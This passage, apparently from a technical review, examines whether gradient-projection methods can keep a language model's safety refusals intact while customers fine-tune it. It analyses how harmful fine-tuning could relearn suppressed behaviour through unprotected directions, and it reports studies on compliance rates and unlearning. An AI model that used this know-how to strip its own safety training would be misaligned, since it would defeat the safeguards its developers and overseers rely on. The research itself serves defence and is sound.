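| Never | 75.7 | 79.6 |
| Every 100 steps | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Every 10 steps | 79.5 | 74.9 |

Frequent refreshing improved learning by nearly 4 points but lowered general ability by almost 5. Chavan and colleagues say this happens because the leading directions rotate, so a direction protected at first can later become partly free. But their projection leaves every protected direction and its singular value unchanged between refreshes, so the protected set can change only when a free direction grows stronger than a protected one.

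If a matrix has singular values 5, 2 and 1 and its two strongest directions are protected, training can alter only the third. If training raises the third value from 1 to 3, a refresh will protect the directions with values 5 and 3 and free the one with value 2. This protects what the new task has already learned and gives it another direction to use. But the freed direction belonged to the original model, and later steps can overwrite whatever depended on it. When 99% of directions are protected, the weakest of them have small singular values, so a modest amount of training could displace them. A refusal that safety training had stored in those directions would be among the first things to lose protection.

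OGD's refresh has a different effect because it recalculates the gradients of the model's outputs on old examples. Bennani and colleagues found that OGD forgets more when those gradients change during training, at least in networks that are not large relative to their data. In the network with output w₁w₂, refreshing the gradient at every tiny step keeps the weights on the curve w₁w₂ = 1. When the first weight reaches 1.5, the second is 0.667 and the output is still 1. With the original gradient, the output would be 0.75.

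This refresh also permits movement that the original rule prohibited. At (1.5, 0.667), about 13% of the squared length of a permitted step lies along the original protected direction, (1, 1), and here that movement is needed to keep the output steady. A provider would therefore do better to refresh from stored harmful prompts and their original refusals than from the weights alone, because the weights contain no record of the behaviour to preserve.

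Computing time limits how often anyone can refresh the basis. For Qwen3-8B, Chavan and colleagues estimate that projection alone adds 1.5% to the time of a training step, and that refreshing every 10 steps brings the total overhead to 37.6%, or 4.7% if eight processors share the work. *Beyond Low-Rank Parameterization* (2026) also finds frequent refreshes computationally demanding in a related setting, where the basis is used for efficient learning rather than protection. In one attention matrix of Llama-3-8B, the main gradient directions drifted during fine-tuning on mathematics until an old basis no longer matched them well. A provider that refreshes rarely to save time may therefore be restricting its customers' training with a basis that no longer fits the model.

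## How much room the constraint leaves for learning

Later training cannot use any protected direction. If the protected subspace grows to contain all of a layer's input directions, projection reduces every gradient to zero and the layer stops learning, which is called capacity exhaustion.

Suppose a layer has 100 inputs and each task needs 20 protected directions. Five tasks that share no directions fill the layer. If each new task shares half of its directions with the earlier ones, it adds only 10, and the layer has room for nine tasks. How soon a network runs out of room therefore depends on how similar its tasks are as well as on how many there are.

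Saha and colleagues used GPM to train a reduced ResNet-18 on five very different image collections in turn (CIFAR-10 photographs, MNIST digits, house numbers, printed letters and pictures of clothing). After the fifth, GPM had blocked 78% of the gradient space. On miniImageNet, where all the tasks come from one photograph collection, the same kind of network took 20 tasks to reach 76%. Learning on the five collections had not yet suffered much, as average accuracy was 91.2%, compared with 91.5% for joint training. But at that rate, a seventh collection would have used up the remaining space unless it shared many directions with the others.

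GPM can keep learning this long only because it leaves the weaker directions unprotected. In *Sparsity and Heterogeneous Dropout for Continual Learning in the Null Space*, Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues (2022) point out that with full protection, the free subspace could be empty after a few tasks.

If a provider fine-tunes a separate copy of its model for each customer, every copy starts with the same protected subspace, so adding customers does not reduce the room for learning. The suppressed behaviours themselves can still take up that room. A policy that covers weapons, fraud and self-harm in 20 languages may need as many protected directions as a long sequence of dissimilar tasks.

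### Two bounds on the trade-off

Kong and colleagues put the trade-off into mathematics in *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning*. Let P be the projector onto the free subspace, gₛ the new task's gradient at step s, and η a sufficiently small learning rate. If each step uses all the training data, so that there is no sampling noise, their first bound simplifies to

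new loss after training ≤ new loss before − (η/2) Σ ‖Pgₛ‖².

Only the permitted part of the gradient contributes to the guaranteed drop in loss. If the gradient is (3, 4) and only the first direction is free, a step with η = 0.1 lowers the loss by at least 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. Freeing the second direction as well raises this minimum to 0.05 × 25 = 1.25.

The second bound limits forgetting, measured as the rise in the old tasks' loss. For a single layer it is

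forgetting ≤ η Σ ‖P‖ ‖gₛ‖ ‖hₛ‖ + (c/2) η² Σ ‖P‖² ‖gₛ‖²,

where hₛ is the old tasks' gradient and c limits how sharply the loss curves. Kong and colleagues argue that ‖P‖ grows with the free subspace, so more freedom means a looser limit on forgetting. But if ‖P‖ is the usual norm for such an inequality, the most by which P can stretch a vector, it equals 1 for every free subspace that isn't empty. The conclusion survives a small repair. Since the weights move along Pgₛ, one can replace ‖P‖‖gₛ‖ with ‖Pgₛ‖, which can only grow when more directions become free.

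Both results are worst-case limits, and actual learning and forgetting may be far from them. In experiments on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, shrinking the free subspace to give old tasks more protection steadily reduced forgetting, while average accuracy first rose and then fell. On a 20-task version, keeping only the part of the free subspace common to the old and new estimates cut forgetting from 7.7 to 3.7 points and raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.3%.

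### Loosening the constraint

Projection can prevent a network from learning a new task even when most directions are free, if the task requires changes in the protected ones. *TRGP* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that works even with a single weight. The old task maps the input 1 to the output 1, so the weight is 1. The new task maps −1 to 1, which requires a weight of −1. Both tasks use the only input direction, so projection prevents any change to the weight.

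TRGP (trust region gradient projection) gets round this by giving the new task its own way of using the old weights. For each layer, it checks how much of the new task's gradient lies in each old task's subspace and picks the most closely related task. If the columns of B span that task's subspace, the new task uses the weights

W − WBBᵀ + WBQBᵀ,

where Q is a small matrix that TRGP learns for the new task alone. The shared weights W still move only in free directions. In the example, W stays at 1 and TRGP learns Q = −1, which gives the new task the weight it needs. This is the method that beat GPM in the *LibContinual* comparison.

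The old task stays fully protected only if the network is told which task it is doing and leaves out the new task's Q for the old one. A customer's chatbot would presumably use the new Q for every request. In the example, the old input 1 would then give −1 instead of 1, so a refusal protected this way could disappear even though the shared weights preserved it perfectly.

Scaled gradient projection (SGP), which Saha and Roy proposed in *Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection*, slows movement along most protected directions instead of stopping it. If GPM would protect a direction with singular value σᵢ, SGP gives that direction the importance

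λᵢ = (α + 1)σᵢ / (ασᵢ + σ_max)

and multiplies the gradient along it by 1 − λᵢ. The setting α controls how strict the method is, and a very large α turns it back into GPM. Take again the layer with singular values 10, 5, 1 and 0.5, with a threshold that makes GPM protect the first three directions. The table shows how much of the gradient each method lets through.

| Singular value | GPM | SGP, α = 10 | SGP, α = 1 |
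|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 8% | 33% |
| 1 | 0% | 45% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

After the first task, SGP fully freezes only the strongest direction. Importance adds up over later tasks, so a direction that many tasks use eventually freezes too. Saha and Roy report that SGP outperforms GPM on image classification and Atari games.

SGP gives up the guarantee about stored prompts, which is the part most valuable to a provider. Suppose a stored prompt of length 1 lies along the second direction. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.1, as in the earlier paraphrase example, a customer could retrain the model on that prompt in 136 steps if α = 1, or in 551 if α = 10. Under GPM, no number of steps would be enough. The ranking of directions may also be wrong for this purpose. The strongest direction in a language model's activations probably reflects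 what nearly all prompts have in common, so the directions specific to refusals would get weaker protection.

Abbasi and colleagues keep GPM's constraint but try to shrink the subspace each task occupies. In each layer, they pass only the k largest activations to the next layer and set the rest to zero. This doesn't guarantee a small subspace, because different inputs could activate different neurons and together span every direction, but in practice a few neurons came to dominate. In a network with two hidden layers of 512 units, activations with k = 8 or k = 32 spanned fewer dimensions than ordinary activations at every threshold they tried.

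Successive tasks could still compete for the same dominant neurons. To discourage this, the method randomly switches neurons off during training, keeping each one on with probability exp(−αb/b_max), where b counts how often earlier tasks used it. With α = 1, an unused neuron always stays on and the most-used one stays on 37% of the time. The constraint on stored inputs remains just as strict, but the method changes how the network computes, so a provider whose language model already has dense activations would have to retrain it to work this way. Harmful fine-tuning could also use the subspace this frees.

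### Learning in the last 1% of directions

Running out of room for learning seems much less of a threat in large language models. Chavan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on four subjects while protecting the strongest 99% of each weight matrix's singular directions. They used Subspace Tuning, the method discussed earlier for its treatment of Adam and basis refreshes. The table compares the version without refreshes to ordinary fine-tuning. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks covering science, broad knowledge, mathematics, programming and instruction following. It was 81.0 before fine-tuning.

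| Subject | Accuracy before | Ordinary: accuracy | 99% protected: accuracy | Ordinary: general ability | 99% protected: general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 60.2 | 77.6 | 80.1 | 55.5 | 80.0 |
| Finance | 70.5 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 23.7 | 82.3 |
| Pathology | 78.3 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 34.7 | 77.2 |
| Medicine | 74.8 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 36.3 | 78.9 |
| Average | 71.0 | 75.8 | 75.7 | 37.6 | 79.6 |

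The difference in retention is enormous. Ordinary fine-tuning cost the model 43 points of general ability and Subspace Tuning cost it 1.4, with the same average accuracy on the new subjects. (A second table in the paper gives 78.9 instead of 80.0 for the science run, which hardly matters.)

The evidence on learning is weaker than the matching averages suggest. In medicine, both methods made the model worse at the subject. In pathology, the model lost a point with Subspace Tuning and gained two with ordinary fine-tuning. Only science required the model to learn a lot, and Subspace Tuning raised its score there by 20 points. Refreshing the basis every 10 steps produced gains in all four subjects but reduced general ability, as reported earlier.

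After five passes over the science data, Subspace Tuning had lowered general ability by 8.0 points in Qwen3-1.7B, 3.6 in the 4-billion-weight model, and 0.9 in each of the 8- and 14-billion-weight models. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by at least 30 points at every size. Subspace Tuning also learned science better than ordinary fine-tuning from 4 billion weights upwards, by 7 to 9 points, but was 2 points behind at 1.7 billion.

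More protection did not necessarily mean less learning. *OPLoRA* (Xiong and Xie, 2026) protects only the strongest 16 or 128 directions of each matrix. When Chavan and colleagues ran OPLoRA with its published settings, average accuracy on the four subjects was 74.7 and general ability fell to 63.1. When they raised the protected share to 99%, accuracy was 74.8 and general ability fell by only the 8 points reported earlier.

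In one case, the constraint left too little room for learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could not learn its science task with 99% protected, so Chavan and colleagues reduced the share to 90%. The model then learned about as well as with ordinary fine-tuning (67.7% against 68.6%), but it also forgot about as much (5.7 points against 5.5). In a separate finance test with Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose as the protected share increased to 90%, then fell at 99%.

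"One per cent" also understates the free space. A square attention matrix in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs. On each side 41 directions stay free, so 41 × 41 = 1,681 numbers describe any permitted update. The larger matrices have 4,096 dimensions on one side and 12,288 on the other. Subspace Tuning protects 4,055 directions on each side, which leaves 41 free on the short side and 8,233 on the long one, or about 338,000 numbers per matrix. Over the whole model, the free space comes to about 39 million numbers, roughly as many as LoRA would train at rank 14. People regularly teach models new tasks with LoRA of that size, so it is less surprising that a skill fits in the free space.

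Subspace Tuning also leaves the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, unconstrained, but a merging experiment makes it unlikely that the new skills were learned mainly there. Chavan and colleagues trained separate models on science, medicine and finance. They then added together the changes each model had made to the projected matrices and took everything else, including the embeddings, from the original model. Merged pairs were nearly as accurate as the separate models, though merging all three reduced accuracy more. So the projected matrices must hold most of what the models learned, and the same small free space can hold at least two skills at once.

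### Room for a relearned skill

If a model can learn finance in the free 1%, it may also be able to relearn to answer questions about weapons there. Relearning might need less room than learning a new subject, since fine-tuning often only has to revive what suppression left in the weights. Subspace Tuning uses no information about which directions a refusal depends on, and it handles a harmful dataset the same way as any other new subject.

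If complying with a harmful request required changes to the leading directions, protecting them would instead slow relearning or prevent it. Chavan and colleagues did not test either possibility, since they did not measure refusals or try to restore a suppressed behaviour. A direct test would be to fine-tune a safety-trained model on harmful examples with 99% of directions protected and count how many more steps the model needs before it complies with new harmful requests.

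The results are more promising for accidental loss. The model scored 85.6 for following instructions before finance training. Afterwards, it scored 86.0 with Subspace Tuning and 33.1 without it. Models usually learn both instruction following and refusals late in training, so Subspace Tuning may preserve refusals similarly well during harmless fine-tuning. But refusals could depend on weaker directions than instruction following does, and the benchmarks would not reveal their loss.

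### Thousands of edits to one model

Knowledge editing is a test case for making many small changes while preserving a large body of knowledge. Each edit changes one fact, such as the city a model names as a country's capital, by calculating a weight change directly instead of training. *AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a projection to this calculation. It collects activations for knowledge that should stay the same, finds the directions in which they are close to zero, and confines every edit to those directions. It computes the projector only once, and protects the facts inserted by earlier edits with a penalty in the calculation rather than with the projector.

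The original tests went up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, went up to 10,000, in batches of 100. They counted an edit as successful if the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one. After 2,000 edits, success was between 97% and 100% in all four models they followed. After 5,000, it was between 48% and 49%, about the rate expected by chance. By 10,000, it had recovered to 98% in GPT-J and 69% in Llama3-8B, while the other two models stayed near 48%.

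Llama3-8B also lost general ability. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1. Its score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests and answers harmless ones that sound dangerous, held until about 5,000 edits and then dropped sharply. Edits to ordinary facts had made the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse, but by then they had also damaged nearly all its other abilities.

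Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the free subspace may have filled up, but that is hard to reconcile with GPT-J's recovery, since a full subspace should not reopen after another 5,000 edits. They acknowledge that the recovery may be an artefact of the evaluation. The dip may be one too, because Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, found no such collapse in GPT-J. They made one edit at a time and used a stricter measure, which requires the new answer to be the model's most likely output. The table shows their success rates, in per cent. MEMIT is an older method that penalises changes to existing knowledge instead of projecting them away.

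| Model | Method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 87.1 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B | AlphaEdit | 97.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama3-8B | BetaEdit | 96.8 | 89.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | MEMIT | 97.0 | 85.3 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | BetaEdit | 98.0 | 90.3 | 78.5 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 97.8 | 74.5 | 27.2 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 95.9 | 82.6 |
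| GPT-J | BetaEdit | 98.8 | 96.6 | 86.0 |

On two of the three models, AlphaEdit failed sooner than the method without a projection. Liu and colleagues attribute this to leakage. Like Adam-NSCL, AlphaEdit treats directions with very small singular values as free for updates, so each edit slightly disturbs existing knowledge. In Llama3-8B, this disturbance grew over 2,000 edits and was often larger than MEMIT's.

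BetaEdit brings back a penalty on disturbing preserved knowledge and recalculates the projector every 1,000 edits so that it also covers earlier edits. On Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, removing either change brought success on this test to zero by 5,000 edits. Recalculating the projector protects more directions and so leaves less room. If AlphaEdit had failed for lack of room, BetaEdit should have done worse, yet it still worked after 10,000 edits. Leakage is therefore the better explanation, at least up to that number. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) names two more successors that try to make the constraint last. EvoEdit lets the free subspace change over time, and LOKI needs no stored data.

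After 10,000 edits with BetaEdit, Llama3-8B's accuracy on related but unedited facts had still fallen from 21.8% to 10.2%. When Liu and colleagues increased the penalty too far, the edits themselves stopped working.

These results suggest that, for a provider, a small leak can matter more than a shortage of free directions, because the leak adds up over a long fine-tuning run or a series of unlearning requests. Overlap between the changes also matters. The edits above act on the activation of the fact's subject, which differs for each fact. Liu and colleagues also tried attaching edits to the prompt's last token, often a common word such as "is". Llama3-8B then broke down within 2,000 edits, even with a penalty protecting earlier edits, whereas edits attached to the subject still worked 95.6% of the time.

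## Overlap between suppressed behaviours and useful skills

If a suppressed behaviour and a useful skill depend on the same directions, projection cannot block one without blocking the other. This holds even if the projection removes every update along the protected directions and leaves plenty of other directions free for learning.

In a simple example, a single unit has one input that carries knowledge of biology, a second that marks a harmful purpose, and a third that marks a harmless one. A forbidden request is (1, 1, 0) and a legitimate one is (1, 0, 1). If the provider protects only the second direction, training on the legitimate request proceeds as usual, but half of the forbidden request's squared length lies outside the protected subspace, so the model relearns it at half the usual speed. Protecting the first direction as well stops that relearning completely, but the model then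 learns the legitimate request at half speed. To forbid the knowledge itself, (1, 0, 0), the provider has to protect the first direction, which slows training for every biology customer.

### Tasks that share inputs

Hess and colleagues' warning that orthogonal projection can fail when tasks share inputs draws on research into conceptors, which are softer versions of a projector. He and Jaeger (2017), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference by Conceptors*, protect each input direction by the share

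σ / (σ + α⁻²),

where σ is the average squared activation along that direction and α is a setting. With α = 9, a direction with σ = 1 gets 99% protection and one with σ = 0.01 gets 45%.

He and Jaeger measured how much the inputs of two tasks overlap, on a scale from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for matching ones. Ordinary digits and digits with shuffled pixels scored about 0.3, while the digits 0 to 4 and the digits 5 to 9 scored about 0.95. When they removed the protected part from images of the digits 5 to 9, the digits became much harder to read, and the network had to learn from what remained.

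After training on one half of the digits and then the other, the model still classified all ten with 94.9% accuracy, slightly above the previous best of 94.1%. An overlap of 0.95 therefore made learning harder but did not prevent it, at least with a soft projection and easy images. By the same logic, a large overlap with protected prompts would not reliably stop a model from relearning a forbidden behaviour.

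Projection also limits how much one task can help another. *TRGP*, which lets a new task rescale the old weights it builds on, beat GPM by 1.4 to 2.4 points on four benchmarks. On the sequence of five different image collections, Lin and colleagues report 93.6% for TRGP, about two points above even joint training. Most of the improvement came on the harder tasks. Some of the improvement may come from TRGP's extra task-specific matrices, but *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning* (2023) also attributes poor transfer to the strict constraint, and allows updates at an oblique angle to the protected subspace.

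### The part that projection discards

In *Subspace Control*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly examined the part of a gradient that projection discards. They trained Zephyr-7B, an open language model, to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge while keeping its general abilities. The gradients of the unlearning loss and the utility loss sometimes conflict. An existing method, BLUR, handles this by removing the utility gradient's component along the unlearning gradient.

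One experiment started from a model partway through unlearning and took several steps along each of the full utility gradient, the projected gradient and the component that projection removes. Steps along the removed component also lowered the utility loss, as they must when the steps are small enough. Suppose the utility gradient is (3, 4) and the unlearning gradient is (−1, 0). Projection keeps (0, 4) and removes (3, 0). A small step of size η lowers the utility loss by about 25η along the full gradient, 16η along the projected one and 9η along the removed component. The experiment showed that the benefit lasted beyond a single tiny step.

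In the example, though, a step along the removed component raises the unlearning loss by 3η. Whenever the two gradients conflict, the removed component is, to first order, exactly the part of the update that undoes the unlearning.

Huang and colleagues propose a method called SIFT that keeps the strongest components of both gradients and makes them nearly orthogonal, but only at the layers and steps where the two conflict strongly. They also used it to train Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests while following ordinary instructions. On StrongREJECT, a test of resistance to harmful requests, SIFT scored 42.8% and BLUR 35.8%. SIFT also did better on all five tests of general ability, by 1.4 to 2.9 points. SIFT uses a different optimizer, Muon, but this doesn't fully explain the gain, because Muon alone scored 36.4% on StrongREJECT and did worse than BLUR on every ability test. In the unlearning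 experiment, SIFT removed more hazardous knowledge than BLUR while keeping about the same general ability. SIFT took about twice as long to run, but its results suggest that strict projection discards something useful.

### Four experiments on safety subspaces

The most direct evidence on overlap in language models comes from Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*. They used five models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 7 billion weights. For each, they subtracted the weights of the base model from those of the version that its developer had trained to be helpful and safe. They then applied SVD to the difference in each weight matrix. If the k strongest directions form the columns of U, the candidate safety subspace has the projector

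P = UUᵀ.

They also built subspaces from two Llama models that they had fine-tuned only on safe answers. As controls, they used random selections of the same singular directions, as well as directions from a random matrix.

In the first experiment, they fine-tuned the models separately on 20,000 mathematics problems and on 4,000 harmful answers, then kept only the part of each finished update that lay inside the candidate subspace. They measured mathematical skill by accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school problems. Another model rated the answers to harmful requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

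The candidate subspace contained no more of the harmful update's squared length than of the mathematical update's, and no more than random subspaces of the same size contained. But the part of each update inside it changed behaviour more than the part inside a random subspace. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, full fine-tuning raised mathematics accuracy from 47% to 61%. Keeping only the part of the update in the strongest quarter of directions gave 53%, while a random quarter gave 50%. Harmfulness rose from 1.55 to 2.09 with the full harmful update, to 1.80 with the strongest quarter and to 1.66 with a random quarter. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and are not specific to safety.

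The larger models fit this description less well. The table, calculated from their rounded scores, shows how much of the full update's effect is left when only a quarter of the directions remain.

| Model | Maths gain: strongest quarter | Maths gain: random quarter | Rise in harm: strongest quarter | Rise in harm: random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 13% | 39% | 24% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 20% |
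| Qwen-2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 12% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 17% |

In Llama-2 7B, the strongest quarter carried more than three times as much of the harm as a random quarter, but only a third more of the mathematics. In Qwen-2.5 7B, it carried a third of the harm and none of the mathematics. These models gained only 10 and 7 points in mathematics, so one point of noise changes the percentages a lot. Still, their results don't show that the directions amplify both behaviours equally.

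In a second experiment, which is closer to a defence, Ponkshe and colleagues replaced 20% of the mathematics data with harmful examples, which raised Llama-2 7B's harmfulness from 1.74 to 3.08 and its mathematics accuracy from 20% to 30%. They then removed the strongest candidate directions from the finished update. Mathematics accuracy fell faster than when they removed random directions, while harmfulness fell at a similar rate. A provider who removed the supposed safety directions would therefore have done worse than one who removed directions at random.

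They give this result in graphs. Their tables for the mixed data evidently show the reverse operation, keeping the strongest directions, because the scores approach those of the fully fine-tuned model as the subspace grows. Keeping a quarter of the directions gave Llama-2 7B 23% accuracy in mathematics and a harm score of 1.91, whether the quarter was the strongest or random, so the hint of separation in that model had disappeared. It persisted in Qwen-2.5 7B, where the strongest quarter gave a higher harm score than a random one (1.55 against 1.41) and the same accuracy.

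The fall in harmfulness is unlikely to have come from general damage to the models or from their refusing everything. In the two Qwen models checked for these effects, scores on the MMLU broad knowledge test stayed within about a point at every level of projection, and the models refused at most 6% of harmless requests. Projecting one layer at a time, in ten different layers of the smallest Qwen model, didn't separate safety from mathematics either. Llama-3.2 1B showed the same pattern after safety training with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

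### Subspaces that overlap and behaviours that differ

The third experiment compared whole updates. For two updates with strongest directions in the columns of Q₁ and Q₂, the overlap is

‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂),

where k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of directions and the numerator is the sum of the squared entries. It is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 when the smaller one lies inside the larger. If a distinct safety subspace existed, the alignment update and the harmful update should overlap most, since they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. Instead, the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. With the models trained purely on safe answers, the greatest overlap was between the safety and mathematical updates. All pairs overlapped more than chance would predict.

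In the first comparison, the mathematical and harmful updates both came from short training runs that began at the same aligned model with the same settings, while the alignment update came from a developer's much longer training. The mathematical and harmful updates might be similar for that reason alone. This explanation works less well for the second comparison, where all three updates came from short runs.

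Two subspaces can also have a high overlap score and still differ in an important direction. If each has ten directions and they share nine, they score 0.9, but the tenth could be the one that controls refusal. The smallest subspace that Ponkshe and colleagues tested contained 1% of the directions, or 40 in a matrix with 4,096, so they never tested a single direction by itself.

The fourth experiment used activations from 5,000 mathematics prompts and from 5,000 prompts in each of two harmful collections. The two harmful collections did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics prompts. The result held across layers, with earlier tokens, and with a set of harmless prompts designed to test refusals.

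But this measure can't show whether a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose every harmful prompt has activation 1 along some direction and every harmless prompt has −1. Both sets span the same line, so their overlap is 1, yet the sign separates them perfectly. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* found such a separation in fine-tuned models. The fourth experiment therefore doesn't support the broader conclusion that safety is "not linearly separable" in language models.

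Ponkshe and colleagues accept that researchers can find directions that control refusal in a particular model, but dispute that these directions form a stable subspace that encodes only safety and survives fine-tuning. A provider always starts from a particular model, so it may not need universal directions, but it does need them to keep working while the customer's training changes the weights.

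### Removing directions after training and during it

A projection defence constrains each training step, whereas these experiments edited finished updates, and the two can give very different results. For example, suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂, both weights start at 0 and the target is 1. Ordinary gradient descent brings each weight to 0.5. Deleting the change in w₁ afterwards leaves an output of 0.5, so half of the learning disappears. If w₁ stays frozen throughout training instead, w₂ rises to 1 and the model learns the task completely.

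Something similar seems to happen in real models. When Ponkshe and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of directions in a finished mathematics update, Llama-3.2 1B retained one of the 23 points it had gained. Chavan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only in the weakest 1% of each matrix's singular directions, and it learned science at least as well as an unconstrained model. The two studies used different models, tasks and directions, but the difference between their results is very large.

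The second experiment therefore probably overstates how much a customer would lose from a constraint during training. It may also overstate the protection, because harmful training can move into the remaining directions just as mathematics training can. Editing finished updates can't show whether one does so more easily than the other. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies its constraint during training. Its method removes from each safety gradient the component in a subspace of general-ability gradients, and recalculates that subspace at regular intervals. Later updates can then make the model safer in another way, which a single projection at the end doesn't allow.

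The choice of subspace matters too. A developer's alignment training teaches a model to follow instructions as well as to refuse, so the strongest directions of the resulting weight change may well be useful for mathematics. The two models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained purely on safe answers should give a subspace with less of this overlap, but that training lowered harmfulness only from 4.13 to 3.41 in Llama-3.2 1B and from 4.27 to 3.54 in Llama-2 7B. The developers' own versions score 2.80 and 1.74. Even after fine-tuning, the two models trained on safe answers solved only 7.5% and 15.1% of the mathematics problems, so a difference between directions would be hard to detect.

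Other defences build their subspace from activations. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) does this for guard models, which classify content as harmful or harmless. It subtracts the average activation on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones and gives this difference extra weight so that it dominates the subspace. An overlap score can miss this difference. The subspace stays fixed throughout fine-tuning. The projector UUᵀ in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments acts on a layer's output, whereas GPM restricts the inputs to which updates respond, so their results don't test GPM's kind of protection.

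Their findings are strong evidence against deleting the main directions of alignment training from a customer's finished update, but weaker evidence against projection in general. Some papers on projection defences, including *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025), report that a model can keep both its safety and its task accuracy.

### Refusal and hazardous knowledge

The expected overlap also depends on what the provider has suppressed. Refusal is a narrow response. The model only has to recognise a harmful request and produce a few standard sentences, which it can do without forgetting any chemistry or computing.

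Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, show how narrow the overlap can be. They fine-tuned three safety-trained models on school mathematics mixed with 100 harmful examples, until the models complied with nearly every harmful request. Then they trained each model for ten passes on a single example, which an algorithm had picked from 256 candidates. The example was a question about bypassing security checks, followed by a refusal. The table gives compliance with 330 harmful requests and accuracy in mathematics, in per cent.

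| Model | Compliance at the start | Compliance after fine-tuning | Compliance after repair | Maths before repair | Maths after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 84.7 | 84.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 97.0 | 17.3 | 51.2 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 96.4 | 10.0 | 80.3 | 80.2 |

Training on one refusal about computer security restored refusals across many kinds of harm, and the model kept its new mathematical skill. If safety and useful learning were fully entangled, this repair should have damaged that skill. Zhang and colleagues also found that the safety gradient lies mostly in a few directions, and that the main ones point almost opposite to the harmful gradients.

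This conflicts with the claim that any gain in safety must reduce usefulness proportionally, but it doesn't show that protecting those few directions would stop relearning. Gradients describe only the next step, and the important directions can change during training. A small change may also be enough to remove a behaviour that one example can restore.

Hazardous knowledge is harder to isolate because it overlaps with legitimate science. A vaccine researcher and someone planning a biological attack both need to know how a virus enters a cell. If a provider protects its model's refusals, the model can learn this fact and still refuse to help the attacker. But if the provider has made the model unlearn the fact, it must decide whether customers may teach it again. The provider can't use projection to make this decision, because training on the fact produces the same gradient whatever the customer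 intends to do with it.

In the Zephyr-7B experiment, BLUR reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology from 64.1% to 28.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while the MMLU score fell only from 58.2% to 57.1%. The unlearning and utility gradients conflicted only at certain steps, mostly in one of the three layers that the unlearning method adjusts. But the experiment computed the utility loss on general encyclopedia text, so these results are weak evidence about whether hazardous biology is easy to separate from biology lessons.

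MMLU covers dozens of subjects, so a large loss in one area can barely change the average score. If 5% of its questions concerned biology close to the hazardous material, a 20-point fall on those questions would lower the overall score by one point, about the drop that Huang and colleagues observed. A provider would need to test biology separately, both after unlearning and after a biology customer has trained the model under the constraint. The protected subspace is too broad if the model can no longer learn ordinary virology. A model that learns it easily may also relearn the hazardous material.

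## Projection defences for safety training: measured results

Several groups have fine-tuned safety-trained chatbots under a projection constraint. They usually train the model on an ordinary task, often with some harmful examples mixed in, then measure its accuracy on that task and how often it gives unsafe answers to harmful prompts. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes Safe LoRA (2024), which acts only after training ends. It projects the LoRA update onto a subspace calculated from the base and aligned models' weights if the projection would change the update by more than a set amount. Newer defences constrain training itself.

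### Fixing the output on stored prompts

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, closely resembles GPM and Adam-NSCL. It runs 520 harmful prompts through the model, collects the activations X that enter each layer and looks for directions that those activations don't use. If P is the projector onto these free directions, each layer gets the weights

W′ + BAP,

where W′ stays frozen and fine-tuning changes only the LoRA matrices A and B. Since PX = 0, the layer's output on the stored activations is W′X whatever happens to A and B. The projector is part of the layer itself, so Adam can rescale the gradients of A and B without pushing the weights into protected directions.

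This guarantee has two gaps. First, it requires directions that the stored activations never use, but the tokens of 520 prompts could easily span all 4,096 input dimensions of most layers in Llama-2-7B. The model did learn its new tasks, so either the activations span fewer dimensions than their number suggests, or GuardSpace in practice treats weakly used directions as unused. Second, the activations come only from prompts. The model predicts the first word of its answer from the last token of the prompt, so the projector can keep that word unchanged, but it doesn't directly protect the rest of the answer.

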